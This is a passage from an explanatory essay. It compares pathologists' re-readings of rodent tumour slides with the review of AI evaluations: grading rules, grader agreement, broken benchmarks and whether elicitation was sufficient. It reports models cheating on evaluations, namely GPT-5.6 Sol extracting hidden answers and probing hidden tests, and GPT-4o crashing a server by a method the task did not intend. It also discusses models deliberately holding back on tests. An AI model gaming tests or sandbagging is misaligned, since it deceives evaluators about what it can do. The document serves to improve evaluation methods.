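Some of Cruzan's details are wrong, though. His summary table lists 16 control and 36 top-dose rats in which the institute had diagnosed lymphoma "in lung plus others", but his appendix gives 6 and 23. Adding the 10 and 13 rats with lymphoma only in the lungs gives the larger numbers, so he seems to have mislabelled a total. He also writes that the visitors accepted 12 of the 29 lymphomas in the "lung plus others" category, but his list of individual animals supports only 10.

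None of these slips changes Cruzan's conclusion. They make the institute's lymphomas look more widespread at the start, and they make the visitors look slightly more willing to accept those diagnoses. A reader can find the slips without seeing the slides, because Cruzan printed both diagnoses for each animal.

### When the controls gain tumours

A re-reading can also weaken the evidence against a chemical by finding more tumours. This happened with PFOA, which is used to make non-stick coatings. In the 1980s the manufacturer 3M reported a long-term study in which groups of 50 female rats ate food containing 0, 30 or 300 ppm of PFOA. In 2005, while a panel of EPA's Science Advisory Board was reviewing the chemical, 3M and DuPont commissioned a re-reading of the mammary glands. 3M's medical director sent the panel the result in *Submission of Pathology Working Group Report on Mammary Tumors*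 (Zobel, 2005).

Gabrielle Willson, the reviewing pathologist, first re-read all the mammary tissue. A working group consisting of Willson and two other pathologists then examined every tumour that either she or the original study pathologist had diagnosed. The slides carried codes so that the group didn't know the doses, and it took two votes out of three to settle a diagnosis. The members used criteria that the Society of Toxicologic Pathology had published in 1996, long after the original reading. These are the numbers of rats with each kind of tumour, before and after:

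| Rats with mammary tumours, out of 50 | Control | 30 ppm | 300 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, original reading | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| Benign, working group | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Malignant, original reading | 8 | 14 | 5 |
| Malignant, working group | 9 | 16 | 5 |

In the original counts, benign tumours rise with the dose, from 13 in the controls to 21 at the top dose. If PFOA had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. After the re-reading, the counts are 19 and 23, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time. The working group concluded that PFOA hadn't affected the number of mammary tumours.

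Most of the change came from rats in which the study pathologist had diagnosed lobular hyperplasia, an overgrowth of normal gland tissue, and the working group diagnosed fibroadenoma, a benign tumour. Six of these rats were controls, and only two were in each treated group.

The coding makes it unlikely that the working group favoured the controls on purpose, but it only covers the slides that reached the group. Zobel's submission says the working group was masked but doesn't say whether Willson was masked for her first reading. If she knew the doses, she might have looked harder for tumours among the controls' hyperplasias than among the treated rats'. Any lesion she left as a hyperplasia wouldn't have gone to the working group. There is no evidence that this happened, and a table of all the hyperplasias in each group, with her diagnoses, would let a reader check.

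The working group also compared the tumours with those in untreated rats from other studies and found them similar. That comparison is weak support, because the incidence of fibroadenomas varies widely in this strain. One source the group cited reported them in 2% to 75% of untreated females.

The people who do this work also form a small community. Experimental Pathology Laboratories organised both the PFOA and the Ramazzini re-readings, and Jerry Hardisty, who chaired the PFOA working group, was a quality assessment pathologist and panel member in the Ramazzini review. Agreement between two such reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common, though the overlap isn't evidence of bias.

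The dispute over glyphosate, the herbicide in Monsanto's Roundup, was about a single control mouse. In 1983 a contract laboratory reported a two-year study for Monsanto. Kidney tumours appeared in 0 of 49 male mice in the control group, 0 of 49 at the low dose, 1 of 50 at the middle dose and 3 of 50 at the high dose. Largely because of these four tumours, EPA classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen in 1985.

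Monsanto then hired a pathologist to re-examine the kidneys, and he reported a small tumour in one of the controls. EPA asked for more sections of the kidneys, which revealed no further tumours. One of the agency's pathologists didn't accept that the growth in the control was a tumour, but a working group did, so its counts were 1, 0, 1 and 3. The group also reclassified three of the four tumours in treated mice as malignant, but concluded that glyphosate hadn't caused the tumours. EPA's scientific advisers thought the evidence too weak to classify the chemical either way, and in 1991 the agency moved it to the category for substances with evidence that they don't cause cancer.

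The extra tumour doesn't settle the question as clearly as this suggests. A standard trend test checks whether the share of animals with tumours rises with the dose. Chance would produce a trend this strong less than 1% of the time with no tumours in the controls and about 3% of the time with one, which many scientists would still call significant. However, if we compare only the high-dose mice with the controls, the figures are about 13% without the control tumour and about 32% with it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, accepted the working group's counts in 2015 and still considered the trend significant. It classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to people, relying on other evidence as well. By then EPA and IARC disagreed about what the same five tumours meant, which re-examining the slides couldn't have resolved.

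### Why a diagnosis changed

A diagnosis may change because the second reader uses different criteria, because the first reader made a mistake, or because two competent readers disagree about an ambiguous slide. A regulator should respond differently to each. If the criteria are new, older studies may need to be re-read so that they remain comparable. A mistake needs only a correction and a check for similar mistakes by the same reader. If the slide is ambiguous, the regulator should test whether its decision would hold under either diagnosis.

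Most of the published counts mix these kinds of disagreement together. The 1990 dioxin reading looks mainly like a change of criteria, but Squire's remark about the lack of unanimity suggests that many of the slides were also hard to classify. In the methanol study, part of the disagreement was over what to call a cancer. The institute had diagnosed osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, in the skulls of 36 males, and the working group diagnosed it in only six. But the group also found 12 other sarcomas there, a few of which the institute had called osteosarcoma. Someone who compared only the osteosarcoma counts would think the group had rejected more cancers than it did.

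The mammary growths in the PFOA study could belong in any of the categories. The diagnosis may have changed from hyperplasia to fibroadenoma because of the 1996 criteria, the study pathologist may have missed features that counted as a tumour even in the 1980s, or the growths may have been borderline. The working group couldn't ask the study pathologist, who wasn't available for its meeting.

The clearest error in these cases is Cruzan's mislabelled total, since the correct figures are in his own appendix. Errors of diagnosis are harder to prove. The working group found nasal inflammation in 34 control rats, while the institute had found it in ten. The institute's pathologists may have missed the additional cases, or may have thought mild inflammation too ordinary to record.

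A second reader can separate a change of criteria from the other two by classifying each disputed growth twice, once by the original criteria and once by the new ones. If the 1990 working group had done this and found tumours in 18 rats at 10 ng under the original criteria, the new criteria would account for the whole fall from 18 to 9. If it had found 12, it would have disagreed with Kociba about some of the slides as well.

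To separate an error from an unresolved disagreement, it helps to know how the first reader responds, and how the members of the working group voted before they discussed the slide. A first reader who looks again and says "I missed that" has probably made an error. One who still defends the diagnosis, and who has two of the five members on their side, hasn't obviously made one. The entries for a single slide might look like this:

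| Entry in the record | Changed criteria | Corrected error | Unresolved disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader's diagnosis under the original criteria | Same as the first reader's | Different | Often different |
| First reader's response | Would give the new diagnosis under the new criteria | Accepts the correction | Still defends the original |
| Votes before discussion | Mostly agree once the criteria are fixed | Mostly agree | Split |

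The first reader may be dead or unavailable when a slide is re-read, as in the PFOA case. It therefore helps to write down the reason for a borderline diagnosis when making it, even in a few words such as "compresses the surrounding tissue". A later reader can then check whether that feature is on the slide and whether it still supports the diagnosis.

The ETBE worksheets are a good model for the rest of the record. For each animal, they list the institute's diagnosis, the quality assessment pathologist's comment and the working group's consensus, and they mark the animals the group didn't review. They don't show how each member voted or why the consensus differed from the earlier diagnoses. If they had columns for votes and reasons, an outsider could tell whether the panel was divided over the rat with the disputed mouth tumour.

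The record should also show how the organisers chose the slides and who knew the doses at each stage, including during that selection. The PFOA working group was masked, but masking doesn't show that its slides were chosen fairly. The Ramazzini working group sometimes lacked the slides it needed to apply its own test for lymphoma. The record should also include who paid for a re-reading, because this gives a reason to examine the selection closely, though it can't show which diagnosis is right.

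## Reviewing how AI outputs were graded

An evaluator who doubts a grade can go back to the transcript, just as a pathologist can go back to a slide. The grading rules can affect the result as much as how the transcript is read. In June 2026 one research group published three estimates of the same model's ability from the same set of runs. The estimates differed only in how the group treated runs in which the model had cheated, and the largest was more than 20 times the smallest.

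### What a grader has to decide

Even when a program does the grading, as in the hidden-file task, someone has to decide which runs to count. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 30 succeed, 55 fail and 15 stop early. The pass rate is 30% if the 15 count as failures and 35% if the evaluators leave them out. Runs that stopped because the practice server crashed should be left out, since they aren't evidence about the model, but runs that stopped because the model used up its computing budget are failures under the stated conditions. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, list removing incomplete runs as a step in preparing transcripts, but add that what to exclude depends on the purpose of the analysis. An evaluator who removed all 15 without checking why they stopped might discard real failures.

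Written answers require more judgment from the grader. A rubric, or list of criteria, might give one point for each of ten steps in fixing a laboratory procedure. If the model recommends the right step at slightly the wrong temperature, one grader may give the full point and another nothing. Three such steps could move a score from 5 to 8, which would turn a fail into a pass if the pass mark is 7.

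Graders also have to decide what counts as cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an awkward case in one of its own tests, which asked a model to disable a server by exploiting a particular known weakness. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success. A real attacker might not care which method worked, but the task was meant to test whether the model could exploit the weakness, which is harder.

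CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the agency now tells models that such an attempt will count as a failure. The agency also relaxed a rule that had forbidden models to look up any additional information about the weakness. They may now download the target's source code, because human researchers often do. A grader applying the old rule would fail a run that a grader applying the new one would pass, even if they agreed about everything the model did.

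### Three results from one set of runs

METR, a nonprofit research group, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR reports the result as a "50% time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

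METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model that it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. Its estimates depended on what it did with those runs:

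| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The three rules can give different success rates for the same attempts. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating successfully five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 40% (two of five) if the evaluators discard the attempts in which it cheated.

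Each rule rests on an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be false if it merely took the easier route. Counting it as success treats finding the hidden answer as equal to doing the work. Discarding the runs assumes the model would have done about as well in them as in the rest, but a model may be more likely to cheat when a task is too hard for it. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

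METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A reviewer of that conclusion would need to see those scores as well as the transcripts.

A second grader could check whether METR had labelled each run correctly, and might find cheating that it had missed. But two graders who agreed on every label could still disagree about which row of the table to use. Evaluators can choose the rule before they see the results, and they can report what the other rules would have given, as METR did. A reader can then see that the choice matters, much as a toxicologist could report the NOAEL under both readings of a disputed lesion. (That comparison is an inference; METR doesn't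 draw it.)

METR's relationship with OpenAI also resembles a contract laboratory's relationship with a sponsor in that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

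### How well graders agree

Evaluators often use one AI model to grade another because people can't read everything. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that a single task can use between 100 million and a billion tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Researchers usually check a model grader by comparing its verdicts with people's on a small sample. Most of these comparisons concern whether a response is safe, which is a simpler question than whether it would give an attacker substantial help.

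*Intent Laundering* (2026) compared a model grader with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 responses. The model agreed with the majority on 90% of them, while pairs of experts agreed on 82% on average. The paper concludes that the model can serve as a reliable judge. But agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one other person. With three experts choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", 82% average agreement means they were unanimous on 73 responses and split two to one on 27. The average expert therefore sided with the majority 91% of the time, about as often as the model did. This comparison slightly favors the experts, because each expert's vote helped form the majority, but it gives no reason to think the model was the better grader.

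*Chain of Risk* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between pairs of graders who each gave a model's written reasoning a severity score from 1 to 5. On 80 examples, a model and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time, and two people did so 80.9% of the time. The sample is small, but this is decent evidence that the model graders agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

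Agreement figures can hide which way a grader errs. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a model's verdicts matched human annotation on 234 of 270 responses. The paper gives the false negative rate as 9.6% and says the model missed one violation in ten. But that rate divides the 26 missed violations by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe, so the model missed about 13% of them. The model also wrongly flagged ten of the roughly 75 safe responses, also about 13%, although the paper describes it as rarely too strict.

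Percent agreement can also be high because one verdict is much more common than the other. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harmful replies in mental-health conversations, a model's agreement with two domain experts and their consensus ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on at least 64% of the replies. The researchers also left out any reply that an expert had marked neutral, so the comparison excluded some of the cases where a second opinion would have been most useful.

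Leaving out cases can also raise the agreement rate. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a person and a model agreed on 46 of 59 cases, or 78.0%. After the researchers dropped five cases, three of them disagreements, the rate rose to 81.5%. The paper reports both figures, so readers can see how much the exclusion mattered.

Agreement tends to be lower when graders give partial credit. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested responses in Indian languages, people and a model agreed more when they chose only between safe and unsafe than when they used a graded scale. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, three experts gave scores out of 100. Their average scores for defence were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2. With a pass mark of 60, two of the experts would have passed the average run and the third would have failed it.

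The model grader in *FUSE* ranked the runs much as the experts did, but scored them 23.8 points higher for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. The paper therefore uses the grader's scores only to compare models. That is reasonable, but someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release usually needs to know whether its score is above a fixed threshold, and a 20-point offset could easily change the answer.

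Using several model graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models often disagreed about the same response and were better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice. A model may also refuse to grade a response, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for 12 of the sampled responses in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). If a grader refuses most often when the content is most dangerous, the remaining scores will make the tested model look safer than it is.

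### Two graders and 200 outputs

Suppose two experts independently grade the same 200 outputs from a dangerous-capability evaluation, with these results:

| | Second grader: pass | Second grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: pass | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First grader: fail | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The two graders agree on 180 of the 200 outputs, or 90%. Each passes 15% of the outputs, so by chance they would agree 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the time, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Most of the outputs they agree on are ones they both failed. They agree on only half of the 40 outputs that at least one of them passed.

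The graders disagree on 20 outputs, but both would report a pass rate of 15%, so an evaluator who compared only their totals would see no disagreement. The final pass rate can range from 10%, if an adjudicator fails all 20, to 20%, if the adjudicator passes them all. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes more than 12%, the adjudicator's decisions can determine whether the promise applies.

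A second grading of all 200 outputs would find all 20 disputes, but a partial review could miss half of them. If the second grader sees only the 30 outputs that the first grader passed, they will dispute ten, and the pass rate can fall from 15% to 10% but can't rise. If they see only the 170 failures, they will dispute the other ten, and the pass rate can rise to 20% but can't fall. Pathology reviewers face a similar problem when they re-read every recorded tumour but not every growth that the first reader called hyperplasia, although this comparison is again an inference.

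Checks for cheating tend to focus on outputs that were graded as passes. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the results. This is sensible, but by itself it can only make a model look less capable. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, wrongly failing an output is the more worrying mistake, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

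Evaluators can save time by choosing borderline cases from both groups. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that barely passed or failed, tasks whose scores varied widely across repeated attempts, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Disagreements between model graders can also help identify difficult cases. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models score each transcript for cheating.

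In the example, suppose the first grader marks 40 outputs as uncertain, including 16 of the 20 disputes. The second grader can find 80% of the disputes by reading a fifth of the outputs. In the other four, the first grader was confident and the second would have disagreed. Those four could move the pass rate by up to two percentage points.

A random sample of the other outputs would help find such cases, but it has to be fairly large. Mohl and colleagues calculated that reviewers who spot 80% of the flaws in the transcripts they read need to read about 75 transcripts and find no flaws to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. Among the 160 outputs that the first grader was sure about, a 5% rate would mean eight flawed outputs, enough to change the pass rate by four points.

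If the graders discuss the 20 disputes and save only the final grades, a reader will see 200 agreed verdicts and be unable to tell that the pass rate could have been 10% or 20%. Keeping the original grades would show this, and recording the reasons for each decision might show that many of the disputes have the same cause. For example, 12 of them might be about whether an attack counts as successful if it works only after the server restarts. The adjudicator can settle that question once, then look for the same issue among the 180 outputs on which the graders agreed. CAISI used disagreements between its model reviewers to find and rewrite unclear rules, and it recommends storing the labels from human review so that evaluators can reuse them.

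It also matters whether the graders reached their verdicts independently. Mohl and colleagues had people check their automated scanners on 742 transcripts. These reviewers could see the scanners' output and settled ambiguous cases together. Seeing the output helped them find flaws they might have missed, but the resulting agreement doesn't measure how often independent reviewers would agree.

### When both graders are wrong

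Two graders can agree because they have made the same mistake. Suppose eight of the 160 outputs that both experts failed were correct, and the experts failed them because the answer key was wrong. The agreement rate would still be 90% and kappa would still be 0.61. A third expert with the same key would probably fail those eight too. To find the mistake, someone would have to solve the tasks independently or check the key.

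The same thing can happen with cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared looking for unusually high scores with having another model read the transcripts. On one set of runs, both methods found the same two cases, the model found two more, and the high scores revealed one more. The model therefore caught two of the three cases found through high scores. If it caught two-thirds of all cases, its four detections would imply about six in total, one more than METR had found. This estimate rests on very few cases and assumes that the methods miss cases independently, but a well-hidden case could easily escape both.

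Audits of the tests themselves provide better evidence of shared mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear instructions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many unfair tests had survived this review.

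OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working code. One test required a function name that wasn't given in the problem. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instructions. Rerunning those tests on the same code would give the same wrong grade.

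The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that o3, a strong model, often failed. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500, and there may be others among those that OpenAI didn't audit. Choosing problems this way was good for finding tests that were too strict, but it would miss most tests that accept bad code, because o3 would have passed most of those problems.

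OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing it too. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

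The engineers were much more likely to report tests that let incomplete work pass. They chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. Neither group re-read the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the audit can't show how many faults it missed.

A faulty benchmark can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the broken tasks these models passed must make up at least about 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may have come from tests that were too lenient, and others from memory, since models sometimes learn the answers to public problems in training. When OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, it found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible, and that in one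 of them the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes.

Expert-written answers have similar problems. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by mathematicians. A model gets one point for a correct final answer and none for an incorrect one, so a grader has no room to be lenient or harsh. But in May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI promised a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores.

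Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a higher final number, with the June update addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In the hardest tier, it corrected or removed 19 of the original 50. Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

After the correction, models ranked in much the same order but all scored higher, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Someone using the old version to choose the best model at mathematics would usually have chosen correctly, but could have been wrong to conclude that a model was still below some level of ability. Epoch has kept the old version available, so readers can check whether a higher score came from a better model or a corrected problem.

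## Reviewing whether elicitation was sufficient

Even when every grade is correct, a low score may only mean that the evaluators got less out of the model than somebody else could. Saying that the model can't do a task implies that a reasonable amount of extra effort from the evaluators wouldn't have changed the result, and someone has to judge whether that is true.

When a model succeeds at a task, reviewers don't need to judge whether elicitation was sufficient. If the model breaks into the practice server and reads the hidden file, it has the ability to do so, however crude the setup was. Sufficiency therefore matters most when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

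That claim is harder to review than a diagnosis. A second pathologist can find a growth that the first one missed, because it is still on the slide. A transcript contains only what the evaluators tried, so a reviewer could read a thousand of them without learning that a different tool would have let the model succeed. A closer parallel in toxicology, though again an inference, is tissue that never reached a slide. In the benzophenone case, the increase in kidney tumours appeared only after pathologists examined extra sections. But a laboratory could in principle slice a whole kidney, whereas nobody can try every way of using a model.

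A reviewer can refute the claim that a model can't do a task by getting the model to do it. If the reviewer tries and fails, the claim becomes more credible but isn't proved. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have often found abilities that nobody knew a model had, sometimes long after its release.

### The parts of the judgment

A reviewer who has to say only whether the effort was "sufficient" can offer little more than an impression. More specific questions are easier to answer:

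| Part of the effort | How evaluators could miss an ability | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can't run code or look things up | Would a likely attacker have tools that the model lacked? |
| Prompts | The instructions are unclear or suit a different model | Were scores still improving when the evaluators stopped revising the prompts? |
| Attempts | The evaluators stop after a few failures | How many times could an attacker try? |
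| Budget | Runs end before the model has finished | How many failed runs reached the limit? |
| Refusals | The model declines tasks that it could do | Did the evaluators count refusals separately from failures? |
| Further training | The model has had little practice at this kind of task | Did anyone train it on similar tasks? |
| Holding back | The model recognises the test, or does worse than it can | Do the transcripts mention testing, or do scores jump after a little training? |

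Transcripts can answer some of these questions. Suppose they show that the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks refused ten of the others and tried but failed at 18. It solved 30% of the tasks, but 40% of those it attempted. Neither figure shows how it would have done on the ten it refused, which may be the most dangerous. To find out, the evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

The 18 failures may also have different causes. If 15 of them hit the budget limit while the model was still making progress, a larger budget might have turned some into successes. If the model gave up early every time, more budget alone probably wouldn't help. The UK's AI Security Institute produces thousands of transcripts when it tests agents, which are models that act through tools. Its science of evaluation team has begun analysing them, according to the institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations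 By Analysing Transcripts* (2025).

Transcripts are less reliable for finding out whether a model held back, since a deliberate failure can look like an ordinary one. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. Further training worked best, so reviewers have good reason to ask whether the evaluators trained the model or only prompted it. But the researchers knew what they had hidden, while in a real evaluation nobody knows whether there is anything to find. A model that had learned to hold back in some other way might also respond differently.

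### One model, two harnesses

Elicitation can have a very large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

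With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. These kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories instead of losing them. These are the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

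| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

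The best scores with the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both use the same setting, the scores differ by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

A reviewer couldn't have judged the elicitation by its cost. The most expensive run in the table scored 35.2%, and every Provider Adapter run cost less than the Standard run at the same setting. More reasoning didn't always help either, since Astra with the Standard harness did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. An evaluator who tried only that harness at low effort would have reported 17.5%.

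OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already argued that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. OpenAI explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

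ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The second is closer to what a dangerous-capability evaluation needs to measure, since an attacker would use whatever features are available. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code during the games, and regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. By the same reasoning, a company worried about cyberattacks would want to know the combined performance.

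Readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%. On that harness, Astra still led by 55 points, not 92.

### Two solved problems or five

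Astra's result in a second test, FrontierMath Erdős, depended on its budget. The test has 68 problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the argument, so graders have nothing to dispute. In the official run, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

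Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. The official run cost about $20,000, and the further attempts brought the total to over $220,000. The cheapest solution to any of the three additional problems cost $363, so a $300 limit would have ruled out all of Astra's solutions to them. Epoch AI still gives Astra's score as 3%, because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol and the other models didn't get them.

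Both results are true, but the official one, that Astra solved two problems, is better for comparing Astra with other models. The result of five is a better starting point for estimating what a well-funded user could achieve, though even that might be too low.

The official score also required a judgment about the budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* discloses that OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the software calculated the cost of each attempt using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and failed attempts that appeared to stop at the $300 limit had really spent between $545 and $572. Astra solved a third problem during this run for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom excluded because it was over the limit.

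They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect. When Astra had spent $300 at the true prices, its budget display showed only about $160, and Astra might have worked differently with a correct display. A reviewer could reasonably prefer to repeat the run, but can at least see the decision and estimate its effect. The exclusion accounts for at most one problem, and the rest is whatever Astra would have gained or lost by pacing itself differently.

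### What repeated failure can rule out

Evaluators often support a claim of inability by pointing out that the model failed many times. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

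p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten failures, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. If the true success rate were higher, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be more than 95%.

| Failures, with no successes | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A low success rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. After 100 failures, the true success rate could still be 3%, and at that rate an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a success would allow the attacker to do and whether a failed attempt would expose them.

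The extra Erdős attempts show that a few failures establish little. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 problems, two to five per problem, and solved none of them. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% on that problem, and two failures with up to 78%. The upper limit would be under 2% if all 172 attempts had been at a single task. Astra solved each of two other problems in one of three attempts. If its true success rate on a problem were one in three, it would still fail all three attempts about 30% of the time.

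The calculation also accounts only for bad luck within the setup that the evaluators used, and puts no limit on what the model could do with a better one. If a faulty tool spoils every attempt, evaluators can't tell from a hundred failures what the model would do with a working tool. In the ARC-AGI-3 game where every leading model got stuck on the first level, more attempts with the same harness would have produced more failures and a lower, more precise estimate, which would have been more misleading about what the models could do with a better harness.

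Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. At least five of the 17 must have been among the 56 problems on which Astra had repeatedly failed. Other models or people may have found those solutions, so they aren't evidence that Astra could have done so. But they show how quickly a claim that AI can't solve a problem can become false, even when it rests on several expensive attempts.

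### What evaluators are expected to do

An evaluation protocol from METR (2024) separates elicitation from the final test. The evaluators first improve their prompts and tools on development tasks, then run the model on different tasks with a fixed token budget and number of runs. The separation prevents them from tuning the setup to the answers of the final test, which would make the model look more capable than it is.

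METR's protocol calls for the elicitation, budget and number of runs to be "appropriate", so somebody still has to decide what is appropriate. METR warned that even after some effort, evaluators might not know whether different circumstances would bring out much stronger abilities. It intended the protocol only as a conservative early warning.

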